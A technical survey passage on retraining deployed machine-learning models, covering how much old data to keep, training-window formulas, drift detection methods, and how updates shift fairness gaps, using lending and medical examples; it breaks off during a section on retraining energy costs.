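# Retraining Deployed Models: Keeping or Discarding Old Data, and the Fairness Risks of Each

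## What does a team choose when it retrains a deployed model?

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer fits to past examples. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to spot patients at risk, and colleges to predict which students will drop out. Fitting the rule is called *training*, and using it on new cases is called *deployment*. Because a deployed model stays fixed while the people and conditions it deals with change, most teams eventually fit it again with newer examples, which is called *retraining*. They then have to decide what to do with the old examples. Old records make the model's estimates more stable and usually include more people from small groups, but they may describe conditions that no longer hold or reflect past discrimination. Recent records are up to date, but there are fewer of them. The team's choice influences how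 often the model is wrong and whom its errors affect.

A lender, for example, might score loan applicants with a model trained on past borrowers. For each borrower, it has inputs $X$ (income, existing debt, years in the job) and an outcome $Y$, either repayment or default. Training finds the function $f$ that predicts the probability of repayment from $X$ with the smallest total penalty for wrong predictions over the training records. The lender computes $f(X)$ for each new applicant and approves those above a cut-off. Every month, more loans end and add a new batch of repayment records. The original model was trained on batch $D_0$, the next month's batch is $D_1$, and the latest is $D_t$.

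The monthly schedule is realistic for at least some lenders. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit-scoring firms in Nairobi, an interviewee at a large bank said the bank updates its behavioural models monthly for every category of loan. A startup in the same study updated less regularly because its staff trusted their assumptions about borrowers' psychology more than constant updating.

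### Which records go into training

Suppose every batch holds 1,000 loans and two years have passed since launch, so that $t = 24$. The lender now wants a model for next month's applicants. These are its main options, with $\cup$ meaning that it pools the batches:

| Option | Training set once $D_t$ has arrived | Loans used at $t = 24$ |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model (no update) | $D_0$ | 1,000 |
| Cumulative retraining | $D_0 \cup D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_t$ | 25,000 |
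| Recent-window retraining, $w$ batches | $D_{t-w+1} \cup \dots \cup D_t$ | 12,000 if $w = 12$ |
| Last-batch retraining ($w = 1$) | $D_t$ | 1,000 |
| Random subset of the past | $n$ loans drawn from $D_0 \cup \dots \cup D_t$ | 1,000 if $n = 1{,}000$ |
| Weights that decline with age | $D_0 \cup \dots \cup D_t$, with weight $\gamma^{t-k}$ on each loan in $D_k$ | 25,000, with the total weight of about 9,280 new loans if $\gamma = 0.9$ |

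Papers use different names for these methods. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) calls cumulative retraining "full-history" and recent-window retraining "sliding window". *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) calls cumulative retraining "full retraining".

A random subset is mainly useful as a control. Last-batch retraining gives the lender fewer loans to learn from than cumulative retraining does, and all of them are new. A random draw of 1,000 loans is just as small but contains, on average, 40 loans from each of the 25 months. If it beats last-batch retraining, sample size cannot be the reason. Bilionis and colleagues also matched the size of their random subset to the average batch.

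Declining weights soften the choice between keeping and dropping. The lender minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} a_k(t) \sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} \ell\big(f(x),y\big), \qquad a_k(t) = \frac{g_{t-k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{t} g_j},$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction and $g_j$ is the weight of a loan that is $j$ months old. *Distributed Optimization with Streaming Data* (2026) sets out the standard choices for individual samples, and they carry over to batches. Setting $g_j = 1$ for every age gives cumulative retraining. Setting $g_j = 1$ for ages below $w$ and zero beyond gives the recent window. Setting $g_j = \gamma^j$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, gives exponential discounting: at $\gamma = 0.9$ a year-old loan counts for 0.28 of a new one. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the lender is back at cumulative retraining, and as it approaches 0 only the last batch matters. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization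 under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) likewise treats pooling everything, discounting, and using only the latest data as settings of one weighted procedure. So "keep or discard" is really a question of how fast a record should lose its say, and the answer turns on how quickly the world changes compared with how noisy a small sample is.

### When to retrain, and from what starting point

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues separate the choice of when to retrain from the choice of which records to use. A team can retrain "blind", at fixed intervals, or "informed", when a monitoring tool signals that the data have changed. With either timetable, it can use the full history or only a window of it. *When to Retrain* (2026) reports that fixed intervals are the common default in industry. It also notes that the old model keeps making predictions until the new one is ready, a delay that theoretical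 work tends to ignore.

If the lender compares its frozen model with one retrained every month on the latest twelve months of records, it changes both the records and the timetable, and cannot tell which made the difference. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. One of its policies retrained the model every year on the preceding three years of loans. Another used a window of about the same length but retrained only when drift crossed a threshold, which happened once in nine years.

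The team also chooses whether to train *from scratch*, discarding the old model's parameters (the numbers inside it that training adjusts), or to continue from them. For a simple model with a single best fit, such as a standard regularised logistic regression, both routes produce the same model if training runs to completion. For neural networks, the starting point can change the result. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, isolated this effect by keeping all the old data in both cases. They trained an image-recognition network on 70 categories of picture and then on those plus 30 more. Continuing from the old network was slower than starting afresh and produced a less accurate model. Shrinking the old parameters to 0.4 of their size and mixing in a little randomness reversed that result. With further changes to the training procedure, the continued network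 matched the fresh one using as little as about 37% of the computation. These results are from image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about a lender's model, but any description of an update should still state the starting point.

If the lender continues from its existing model and trains on $D_t$ alone, the formula counts this as last-batch retraining, but the earlier months still influence the result through the starting parameters. Last-batch retraining in the strict sense therefore starts from scratch. *Adapting to Change* (2025), a comparison of update methods for models of heat in buildings, lists initial weights and training data in separate columns for the same reason. Two of its methods start from the same general model, but one then trains only on new data and the other trains on new and old data together.

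### Leaving records out and deleting them

When the lender adopts a twelve-month window, it stops training on older files, but it may still keep them for audits, for testing new models, or because the law requires it. In the United States, *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a rule from the federal consumer-finance regulator (the CFPB), requires creditors to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant their decision. A lender with a one-year window therefore stores at least a year of applications that it doesn't use to train its model.

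Conversely, erasing a borrower's file does not change a model that the lender has already trained on it. In *Memory Undone*, Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) distinguish *exclusion*, a decision not to collect, label or include certain data; *erasure*, which removes stored records or access to them; and *unlearning*, which aims to remove the influence of particular records on a trained model. By the usual test, which *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) credits to Cao and Yang, unlearning succeeds if its outcome has the same probability distribution as the outcome of retraining from scratch without the removed records.

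By that test, retraining from scratch on a recent window also removes the dropped months' direct influence, but it takes a lot of compute. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) proposes getting a similar result with less compute by unlearning the oldest chunk of data, then continuing training on the newest.

### How the data change

*Drift* means change over time in the data a deployed model receives or in how well it performs on that data. *When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. *Covariate shift* is a change in $P(X)$, the mix of inputs, while $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same. *Concept shift* is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

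American credit data from the pandemic years contain examples of both covariate shift and concept shift. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of people with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about 23% to 18%. For a lender that uses the score as an input, this changes the mix of applicants, which would be covariate shift alone if people with a given score repaid as before. But between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2023, the delinquent share of subprime auto-loan balances rose from 12% to 15%. The same band of scores now carried a higher risk, which is concept shift.

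Much of that rise occurred because relief programmes had lifted many people's scores out of the subprime band, leaving a riskier group behind, rather than because borrowers were getting into deeper trouble. When Driscoll and colleagues held everyone's score at its 2019 value, the subprime rate for 2023 was about 10%. A model that uses only the current score cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and training it on loans from 2019 would make its risk estimates wrong in either case.

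### Measuring accuracy and fairness

A lender can judge a credit score by how well it ranks borrowers and by how well it is calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repays has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who defaults; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* means that the predicted probabilities match what happens, so about 80% of the applicants given an 80% chance of repaying should repay. Either can worsen while the other holds steady. FICO, which sells the best-known American credit score, says that the odds of repayment at a given score change with the economy, but the score still ranks borrowers well. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is real. When Rahman and Tabassum adjusted a frozen model's probabilities every year without refitting it, average calibration error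 fell from 0.035 to 0.026 and AUC stayed at 0.608. Retraining yearly on a three-year window raised the AUC to 0.661.

A *group gap* is the difference between two groups of people on any stated measure, so it can be a gap in AUC, calibration or decisions. For decisions, the two most common measures are demographic parity and equal opportunity. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions, which here means equal approval rates. *Equal opportunity* requires equal *true-positive rates*, which means that among people who would repay, the same share in each group gets a loan. The two can lead to quite different lending. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives an example with FICO scores in which a lender that met equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, and one that met demographic parity kept 69.8%.

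Even a calibrated score can leave gaps between groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) finds that when FICO scores are calibrated, white borrowers approved under the most accurate rule repay 91% of the time and black borrowers 79%. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that when two groups repay at different rates, no score can, except in edge cases, be calibrated and also have equal false-positive rates (defaulters approved) and equal false-negative rates (repayers refused). A team therefore has to specify which gap it is measuring before it can say whether an update made the model fairer.

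A made-up example shows why. Groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 800 in A and 600 in B would repay. The lender runs the same applicants through its old and updated models.

| | A, old | A, updated | B, old | B, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 640 of 800 | 680 of 800 | 420 of 600 | 492 of 600 |
| Would default, approved | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 200 of 400 | 68 of 400 |
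| True-positive rate | 80% | 85% | 70% | 82% |
| Approval rate | 70% | 72% | 62% | 56% |

The equal-opportunity gap shrinks from 10 percentage points (80 − 70) to 3 (85 − 82). The demographic-parity gap doubles, from 8 points (70 − 62) to 16 (72 − 56), even though the updated model is more accurate for both groups. The old model approved half of group B's future defaulters, and those mistakes raised the group's approval rate. The updated model approves 72 more of group B's good borrowers and rejects 132 more of its bad ones.

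Real data show a similar pattern. Bilionis and colleagues predicted dangerous weeks of high blood sugar in young people with diabetes, and compared patients by their caregivers' level of education. Cumulative retraining produced a smaller equal-opportunity gap than a frozen model (0.17 versus 0.25) but a larger AUC gap (0.10 versus 0.07). These are averages over four small datasets without error margins, so the difference in the AUC gap may be noise. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that even a classifier that is never updated can lose demographic parity when outcome rates shift within a group.

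The invented table gives the outcome for everybody, including the people the lender refused. A real lender can count its approvals by group, but it never observes whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid the loan. This matters because, as *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out, demographic parity needs only the predictions, whereas equal opportunity and calibration need the true outcome even for those who got a negative prediction.

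## How far back should the training data reach?

Adding an extra month of history makes a lender's estimates steadier but, if borrowers are changing, also more out of date. At some point the harm from outdated data outweighs the gain in steadiness, and in a simple case a short calculation gives that point.

### A formula for the best window

Suppose the lender wants a single number, the current default rate. It has $n$ finished loans a month and averages the outcomes from the last $k$ months. Chance makes this average wrong by about $\sigma/\sqrt{nk}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one outcome, and that error shrinks as the window grows. Drift pushes the other way. If the true rate moves by at most $\Delta$ a month, the oldest loans in the window come from a time when it differed from today's by up to $\Delta k$. Roughly, then,

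$$\text{error} \le \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nk}} + \Delta k .$$

The bound is lowest where one more month adds as much drift as it removes noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $\Delta = \sigma/(2\sqrt{n}\,k^{3/2})$, and so

$$k^* = \left(\frac{\sigma}{2\Delta\sqrt{n}}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ (the largest standard deviation a yes-or-no outcome can have), $\Delta = 0.001$ (a tenth of a percentage point a month) and $n = 2{,}500$, the fraction is $0.5/0.1 = 5$. This gives $5^{2/3} \approx 2.9$ months of data, or about 7,300 loans.

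| Window | Loans | Noise (points) | Drift (points) | Bound on error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 months | 7,500 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 6 months | 15,000 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| 12 months | 30,000 | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| 24 months | 60,000 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 2.60 |

The curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. Any window from one month to six gives a bound within about a quarter of the best one, so the lender can misjudge the best window by a factor of two without raising the bound much. At 24 months, which is too long by a factor of eight, the bound has tripled, and under cumulative retraining it keeps rising.

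The figure of 2.9 months is a rough estimate, though, because the drift term treats every loan as if it were as stale as the oldest one. Under steady drift, the average loan is only half that stale, and replacing $\Delta k$ with $\Delta k/2$ lengthens the best window to 4.6 months. The formula is more reliable as a guide to how the window should change when conditions change.

A full prediction model has more to learn than a single average, so it needs more data. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives the equivalent result for yes-or-no classifiers. It measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension $\nu$, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. With the latest $r$ records and drift of at most $\Delta$ per record, the error is of order $\sqrt{\nu/r} + r\Delta$, and the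 best $r$ is of order $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$. A family with eight times the VC dimension therefore needs a window twice as long. If a team switches from a simple scorecard to a large neural network but keeps the same twelve-month window, that window is probably wrong for one of the two models.

### Faster data and late labels

If loans arrive eight times faster, at 20,000 a month, while the world changes at the same speed, the best window halves to about 1.5 months. It holds about 29,200 loans, four times as many as before, and the bound on the error halves to 0.44 points. The extra loans reduce noise and also allow the window to be limited to fresher data, with $k^*$ inversely proportional to the cube root of $n$. By the same arithmetic, a group that supplies only an eighth of the loans has a best window twice as long as the whole portfolio's.

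The gain depends on the new records being independent. Eight times as many clicks from the same customers help much less than clicks from eight times as many customers. If the world changes eight times as fast but records arrive at the same rate, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length and the bound doubles.

Late labels work differently. A lender learns whether a borrower repaid only when the loan ends or fails. If outcomes arrive $L$ months late, the newest usable loan is already $L$ months old, and every other loan in the window is $L$ months staler too. The bound becomes

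$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nk}} + \Delta(k + L).$$

The added $\Delta L$ doesn't depend on $k$, so the best window is still 2.9 months. A one-year delay raises the bound from 0.88 points to 2.08, and no choice of window can undo that increase. The delay also makes the choice of window matter less in relative terms. A twelve-month window is 70% worse than the best one without the delay, but only 29% worse with it. This lender would gain about as much from halving the delay as from cutting its window from twelve months to three. It might halve the delay by training on early missed payments instead of final defaults, though the model would then predict something slightly different.

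Delayed labels also make drift harder to detect. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) points out that monitoring a model's errors assumes each true label arrives before the next prediction. A lender that waits a year for outcomes would detect drift in those errors a year late. It can monitor incoming applications immediately, but *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that detectors of this kind respond only to changes in the inputs, so the lender can't detect concept shift until the outcomes arrive.

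### Breaks, seasons and returning patterns

The formula assumes that records become less relevant little by little, and that older always means less relevant. Both assumptions can fail.

Suppose a new law changes repayment overnight, and conditions were stable before it and have been stable since. The best window then covers about the time since the law, growing by a month each month until the next break, and depends little on $\Delta$. Keeping some older data can still help if the jump in repayment was small. With the figures above, one month of new loans has a noise error of 1.00 point. Adding one month from before the law cuts the noise to 0.71 points but adds half the jump as bias, so the extra month helps if the jump was smaller than about 0.6 points.

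Seasonal patterns violate the second assumption. People who borrow in December may resemble last December's borrowers more than last June's, but a six-month window excludes last December's data. A downturn may also bring back patterns last seen in an earlier downturn, well outside any recent window.

Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, tested how much this matters in a related problem, choosing between model set-ups. An analyst fits each set-up on one stretch of the past, scores it on the periods that follow, repeats this along the whole record and picks the set-up with the best overall score. The analyst must decide how much the older scores should count. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983. Counting all the scores equally made the choice of set-up lag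 behind this change. Using only the latest score worked best when samples were large and worst when they were small, much as the formula would suggest.

In sixteen years of US flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons, and the changes didn't last. Relying on the latest score meant following these temporary changes, and equal weights did best once there were 250 or more flights a month. A large supply of fresh data favoured recency in the earnings data but not in the flight data. A team needs to know whether changes in its data persist before it shortens the window.

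### What old data are worth

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measure how much value data loses as it ages. They train a model on old data, measure its loss (its total penalty for wrong predictions) on current data, and ask how many current records would have produced an equally good model. They call this number the old dataset's *equivalent size*. If 100 old records train a model as well as 60 current ones, the old dataset is 60% effective.

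Their first result is that even an unlimited supply of old data has a finite equivalent size, provided the world has changed at all. With enough old records a model learns the old world perfectly. Its remaining excess error comes entirely from the difference between then and now, and some limited number of fresh records can match that. In symbols, let $P_t$ be the distribution of the data $t$ periods ago and $P_0$ today's. Let $G_0(n)$ be the loss to expect from $n$ fresh records. The equivalent size of infinitely many old records is

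$$G_0^{-1}\big(H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_t)\big),$$

where $H(P_0)$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have and $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the old distribution describes today's data.

For this lender, using only two-year-old loans can cause an error of up to 2.4 points, however many loans there are. A fresh sample of $m$ loans has a noise error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, which falls to 2.4 points at about 430 loans. In the worst case, an unlimited number of two-year-old loans is only as informative as the new loans the lender collects in five or six days.

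Data therefore can't depreciate at one fixed annual percentage, since no fixed percentage of an infinite amount is finite. The rate has to depend on the size of the dataset, and Valavi and colleagues show, under some regularity assumptions, that large datasets lose a larger share of their value with age than small ones do. Noise causes so much of the error with fifty records that their age hardly matters, whereas with fifty million there is little noise left and almost all of the error comes from age.

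Valavi and colleagues conclude from this that a small firm should build up its *stock* of data, meaning what it has accumulated. As the firm grows, it should retrain more often, drop more of the past and rely increasingly on its *flow*, the rate at which new data come in. The window formula implies the same, since $k^*$ falls as $n$ rises. They also conclude that a big archive protects an established firm less than managers and regulators tend to think, because a newcomer with enough recent data can match it.

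They turn the idea into a procedure called *sequential offloading*:

1. For the whole dataset, find its *equivalent time* $t^*$: the single past date from which a dataset of the same size would give the same loss.
2. Consider deleting everything older than $t^*$. The remaining set is smaller but fresher, so it has a more recent equivalent time.
3. Delete if the gain in value per record outweighs the loss of records. If a third of the data would go, each remaining record has to count for more than 1.5 times as much as before.
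4. Repeat until a further deletion no longer helps.

A successful round means the older records were making the model worse, so the firm would have been better off without them even if storage were free. The procedure assumes that relevance declines steadily with age, so it would delete last December's records along with last June's.

To see how fast data loses value in practice, they trained a small, 44.9-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next word in Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018. They trained separate copies on text from different periods, tested each on every other period, and converted the losses into equivalent amounts of current text. After about seven years, 100 MB of text was worth 50 MB of current text. The conversion is sensitive to small changes in loss when an old dataset is still nearly as good as new. A change of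 0.1 then moves the equivalent size by about 50 MB, and some estimates came out above 100 MB, which should be impossible. The seven-year figure is therefore rough, and it comes from a small, old model and Reddit text alone.

The half-life is also an average over very different subjects. A companion study, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021), estimated separate half-lives for Reddit's forums. World news lost half its value in 3.0 years, politics in 4.6 and technology in 12.8, compared with 8.2 for the site as a whole. The estimate for history was 169 years, but this was extrapolated from little more than a decade of posts and means only that no decline was visible. A half-life can also hide a sudden drop. Political text from 2012 lost most of its value in 2015 and reached its low point in February 2016, as the US presidential campaign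 got going. A team relying on the rate of decline it had measured in 2014 would have kept its data too long.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, made a newer and much larger measurement. They took three collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year, with about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. They then measured how much higher each model's loss was on a given year's text than the loss of the model trained on that year. This excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the two years. It was larger for old models on new text than for new models on old text, which is unfortunate because deployed models have to handle text newer than their training data. They report excess loss rather than equivalent size, so their result confirms the decline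 but doesn't update the seven-year figure.

Some of that drift came from the way the text was collected. Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017, the same year that subject matter changed most sharply. Similarly, if a lender started taking applications through a price-comparison site, its data would change a great deal even if no borrower behaved differently.

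### Choosing a window when the drift is unknown

The lender doesn't know $\Delta$, which the formula requires, but can train models with several windows and keep whichever best predicts the latest labelled data. When Thomas and colleagues compared language models trained on all earlier web text with models trained on the last five years, choosing by the most recent year's test scores gave the better model for the following year in 97% of cases. With five-year-old scores on general web text, the choice was right 51% of the time, no better than chance.

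But if the latest batch is small, the test is noisy. Testing on older data as well raises the original problem again, because the team has to decide how far back the test data should reach. Several methods use the data to choose how far back to go.

#### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which is still a standard tool. It keeps a window of recent values, such as defaults or a model's errors. As new values arrive it splits the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points, and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than chance plausibly allows, it drops the oldest values and checks again. Otherwise the window grows. For values between 0 and 1, the usual threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value:

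$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4N}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{N_0} + \frac{1}{N_1}.$$

Here $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of values in the two parts, $N$ is their sum, and $\delta$ sets the tolerance for false alarms. The method limits how often it shrinks the window when nothing has changed and how often it misses a change.

Those guarantees are about alarms, so a window can satisfy them and still be far from the best one for training. ADWIN detects sudden changes well but follows slow drift poorly. Suppose the lender's default rate climbs by a steady 0.1 points a month, with 2,500 loans a month and $\delta = 0.002$. In a window of $K$ months, the averages of the older and newer parts differ by about $0.05K$ points wherever the window is split. That gap first exceeds the threshold at around 40 months. By then the window's average is about two points below the current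 rate, whereas a three-month window would have kept the error below one point. ADWIN would detect a sudden jump of ten points within about two weeks.

ADWIN also needs tuning. *When to Retrain* ran it on a model's errors to decide when to retrain. During calibration, $\delta = 0.002$ gave no false alarms, while the stricter 0.001 sometimes missed an abrupt change altogether.

#### Doubling the window

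Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm targets the model's error directly. It starts with a window containing only the most recent record, so $r = 1$. At each step, it computes the average loss of every model in the family under consideration on the latest $r$ records and on the latest $2r$, then finds the largest difference between the two averages for any model. If that difference is small enough to be noise (the cut-off shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{r}$), the algorithm doubles $r$ and continues. If it is larger, the older half has probably drifted, and the algorithm stops and returns $r$. For 60,000 loans, this takes at most fifteen comparisons.

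The method checks only whether the next doubling would do visible harm, without estimating the drift, and Mazzetto and Upfal prove that this is enough. With high probability, the error is within a constant factor of the best bound that any window could have achieved, even one chosen with the drift known in advance. If there is no drift, the algorithm keeps doubling and does almost as well as training on everything. The result answered an open question, since earlier methods had needed a known limit on the drift.

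The theorem shows how the method scales, but it guarantees little about any one dataset because the proof multiplies the noise term by 21, which is a very large factor for a lender. The largest disagreement over a family of models can also be hard to compute, though the paper shows how to do it for yes-or-no classification and linear regression.

#### The adaptive rolling window

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) starts with the smaller problem of estimating one current average, such as a model's present error rate, from a history that may have drifted. For every possible window, the method computes the average and a margin for noise. It then compares this average with that of each shorter window and treats any difference beyond their combined margins as a sign of drift. The largest such excess becomes the window's estimated bias,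 and the method picks the window with the smallest sum of bias and margin.

Invented default rates show how it works:

| Window | Average default rate | Noise margin | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.0% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 9.8% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 8.0% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The three-month average differs from the one-month average by 0.2 points, well within their combined margin of 1.6, so the method detects no drift. The twelve-month average differs from the three-month average by 1.8 points, more than their combined margin of 0.9. The method counts the excess 0.9 points as bias and selects three months.

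Han and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is as accurate, up to a logarithmic factor, as one from the best window chosen in hindsight. If conditions have been stable since a break, the method does about as well as it would if given the date of the break. If conditions drift by a bounded amount each period, it reaches the best possible rate of error without being given the bound.

To choose a training window, the lender would fit one model per candidate window and compare the models in pairs. For each pair, the method estimates the current difference in their losses, using whatever stretch of past data suits that comparison, and the model with the lower estimated loss advances to the next round. The training and testing windows are therefore chosen separately and can differ in length.

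On simulated data with strong drift and little noise, the method beat every fixed test window. On real data, it fell short of the best fixed window. For Dubai apartment prices, which moved abruptly, its mean squared error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 when testing on the last four months and 0.095 when testing on up to 256 months. For the share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, which drifted slowly, the long windows did best and the method came reasonably close. Its advantage is that users don't need to know beforehand whether their data drifts abruptly or slowly.

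Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, extended the approach to choose the type of model and its training window together, and tested it on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. They scored forecasts by $R^2$, the proportion by which a forecast cuts the squared error compared with always predicting zero. Their procedure reached 0.049, which was 14% better than the best fixed window and more than twice the score from validating on recent data alone. In the 1990 recession, the medium and long windows did worse than predicting zero. In the 2001 recession, the best long window scored 0.117, close to the procedure's 0.125. Shortening the window would therefore have helped in the 1990 recession but might not have helped in 2001.

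*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses a related rule that picks the longest window showing no appreciable shift when compared with shorter ones. All of these methods need labels, so a reporting delay slows them too. They also choose one unbroken stretch ending in the present, so none can skip a bad year and use the good one before it. Han and colleagues leave seasonal patterns to future work.

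### Weighting records by age

Instead of a window, the lender could use exponential discounting, which multiplies a loan's weight by $\gamma$ for every month of age. In the simple model of steady drift this makes surprisingly little difference. Weights that fade by $\gamma$ a month give the same noise as a window of

$$k = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

months, and the weighted average age of the loans is also the same, at $(k-1)/2$ months. With $\gamma = 2/3$ the lender gets the equivalent of a five-month window, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ of a nineteen-month one. Weights that decline in a straight line to zero do slightly better, with an average age about a ninth lower for the same noise.

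The two methods adjust differently after a sudden change. One month later, outdated loans still make up 80% of the weight in a five-month window, compared with 67% under fading weights with $\gamma = 2/3$. After four months, both figures are about 20%. After five, the window contains no outdated loans, while fading weights still give them 13% of the total. This remaining weight is a drawback if the change is permanent. But if the old conditions return, or if some kinds of borrower appear only once a year, the lender still has a few examples to learn from.

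Valavi and colleagues regard deleting old data as second best to weighting it. Deletion gives each record either full weight or none, and there's no reason why the best weights should be so extreme. They defend deletion as the practical option because good weights are hard to find and don't stay good. The best weights depend on how much data a firm has, so they change as its dataset grows, and those that suit a large firm won't suit a small one. A team also can't save time by tuning the weights on a sample of its data. With less data, the best weights shift towards older records, so weights tuned on a sample would count recent data for too little.

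Baranovski's results are more encouraging about rough weights. A decay rate fixed in advance was never the worst of the three policies on earnings or flight delays, while equal weights and using only the latest period each came last at least once. Thomas and colleagues likewise advise against discarding old text when training language models, and suggest sampling documents less often as they age, which keeps some coverage of every period. Training on only the last five years usually gave better predictions of the next year's general web text and biomedical abstracts, but showed no clear advantage on scientific papers from arXiv.

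## What have direct comparisons found about accuracy and cost?

The window formula predicts that recent data should work better where records are plentiful and conditions change quickly, and that a full history should work better where records are scarce. Results from experiments on medical records, data centres and web text are mostly consistent with these predictions. They also suggest that the outcome depends on two factors the formula omits, namely how long each model stays in use before the next update and whether its inputs remain available.

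### Medical records

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, built a benchmark called EMDOT that simulates past deployments. At each past date, it trains a model on the records that existed by then and tests it on that period and every later one, so a model trained on data up to 2010 gets separate scores for 2010, 2011 and so on. A model's *staleness* is the time between the end of its training data and the test. The recent training window covered the latest four periods, which were months for the two COVID-19 datasets and years for the others.

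To control for sample size, Zhou and colleagues also trained models on a random sample of the full history that was the same size as the window. Comparing these models with the full-history models isolates the effect of sample size, and comparing them with the window models isolates the effect of recency.

| Data and outcome | Records | Which strategy had the higher AUC |
|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 patients in hospital: death | 941,140 | Recent window, at every staleness |
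| Pennsylvania COVID-19 patients: death within 90 days | 35,293 | Full history |
| Breast and lung cancer: five-year survival | 462,023 and 457,695 | Equal at first; full history when models were 8 to 22 years stale |
| Colon cancer: five-year survival | 254,112 | Little difference |
| Intensive care: death | 53,050 | Window equal or slightly ahead when fresh; full history afterwards |
| Liver transplant list: death within 180 days | 143,709 | Same as intensive care |
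| Chest X-rays: 14 diagnostic labels | 376,204 | Same as intensive care |

The two COVID-19 datasets cover nearly the same months and similar outcomes, but the window did better in the national data and the full history did better in the Pennsylvania data. The national data gained about 35,000 patients a month on average, as many as the Pennsylvania data gained in two years. An average four-month window held about 28,000 deaths in the national data and about 250 in Pennsylvania. In the national data, the random sample did as well as the full history, so the extra records were no longer helping and the window's advantage came from being recent. In Pennsylvania, the sample did no better than the window and both did worse than the full history, so the full history's advantage came from its size.

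For intensive care, transplants and X-rays, the better strategy depended on how soon the model would be retrained again. A hospital that retrained every year would have lost nothing by using only the last four years of data, while one that went several years without retraining would have done better using all of it. The evidence is weaker for intensive care and X-rays because those databases give dates only to within three years, so the researchers had to assign each record to the middle of its range.

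The lung-cancer data show how a long history can protect a model when an input disappears. In 1988 the cancer registries adopted a new coding scheme for the extent of a tumour, and in 2003 they dropped it. Models trained on four-year windows relied on those codes, and their AUC fell sharply. Models trained on the full history avoided the drop because they had also learned from patients diagnosed before 1988, without the codes. Models trained on the random sample avoided it too, which suggests that the variety of the records mattered more than their number. A lender could face the same problem if a credit bureau stopped supplying one of its model's inputs.

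### Energy use in data centres

Cumulative retraining also takes more computation each time, because the training set keeps growing. Suppose the lender adds 1,000 loan records a month and retrains monthly for ten years. Cumulative retraining would process about 7.3 million records, counting repeats, while a twelve-month window would process about 1.4 million.

Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, measured the energy used by retraining on three public datasets from data centres. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict disk failures at the storage company Backblaze and failed computing jobs at Alibaba and Google. They trained each model on the first half of its dataset, then fed it the second half in monthly, weekly or daily batches. The recent window stayed about the same size, while the full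 history nearly doubled.

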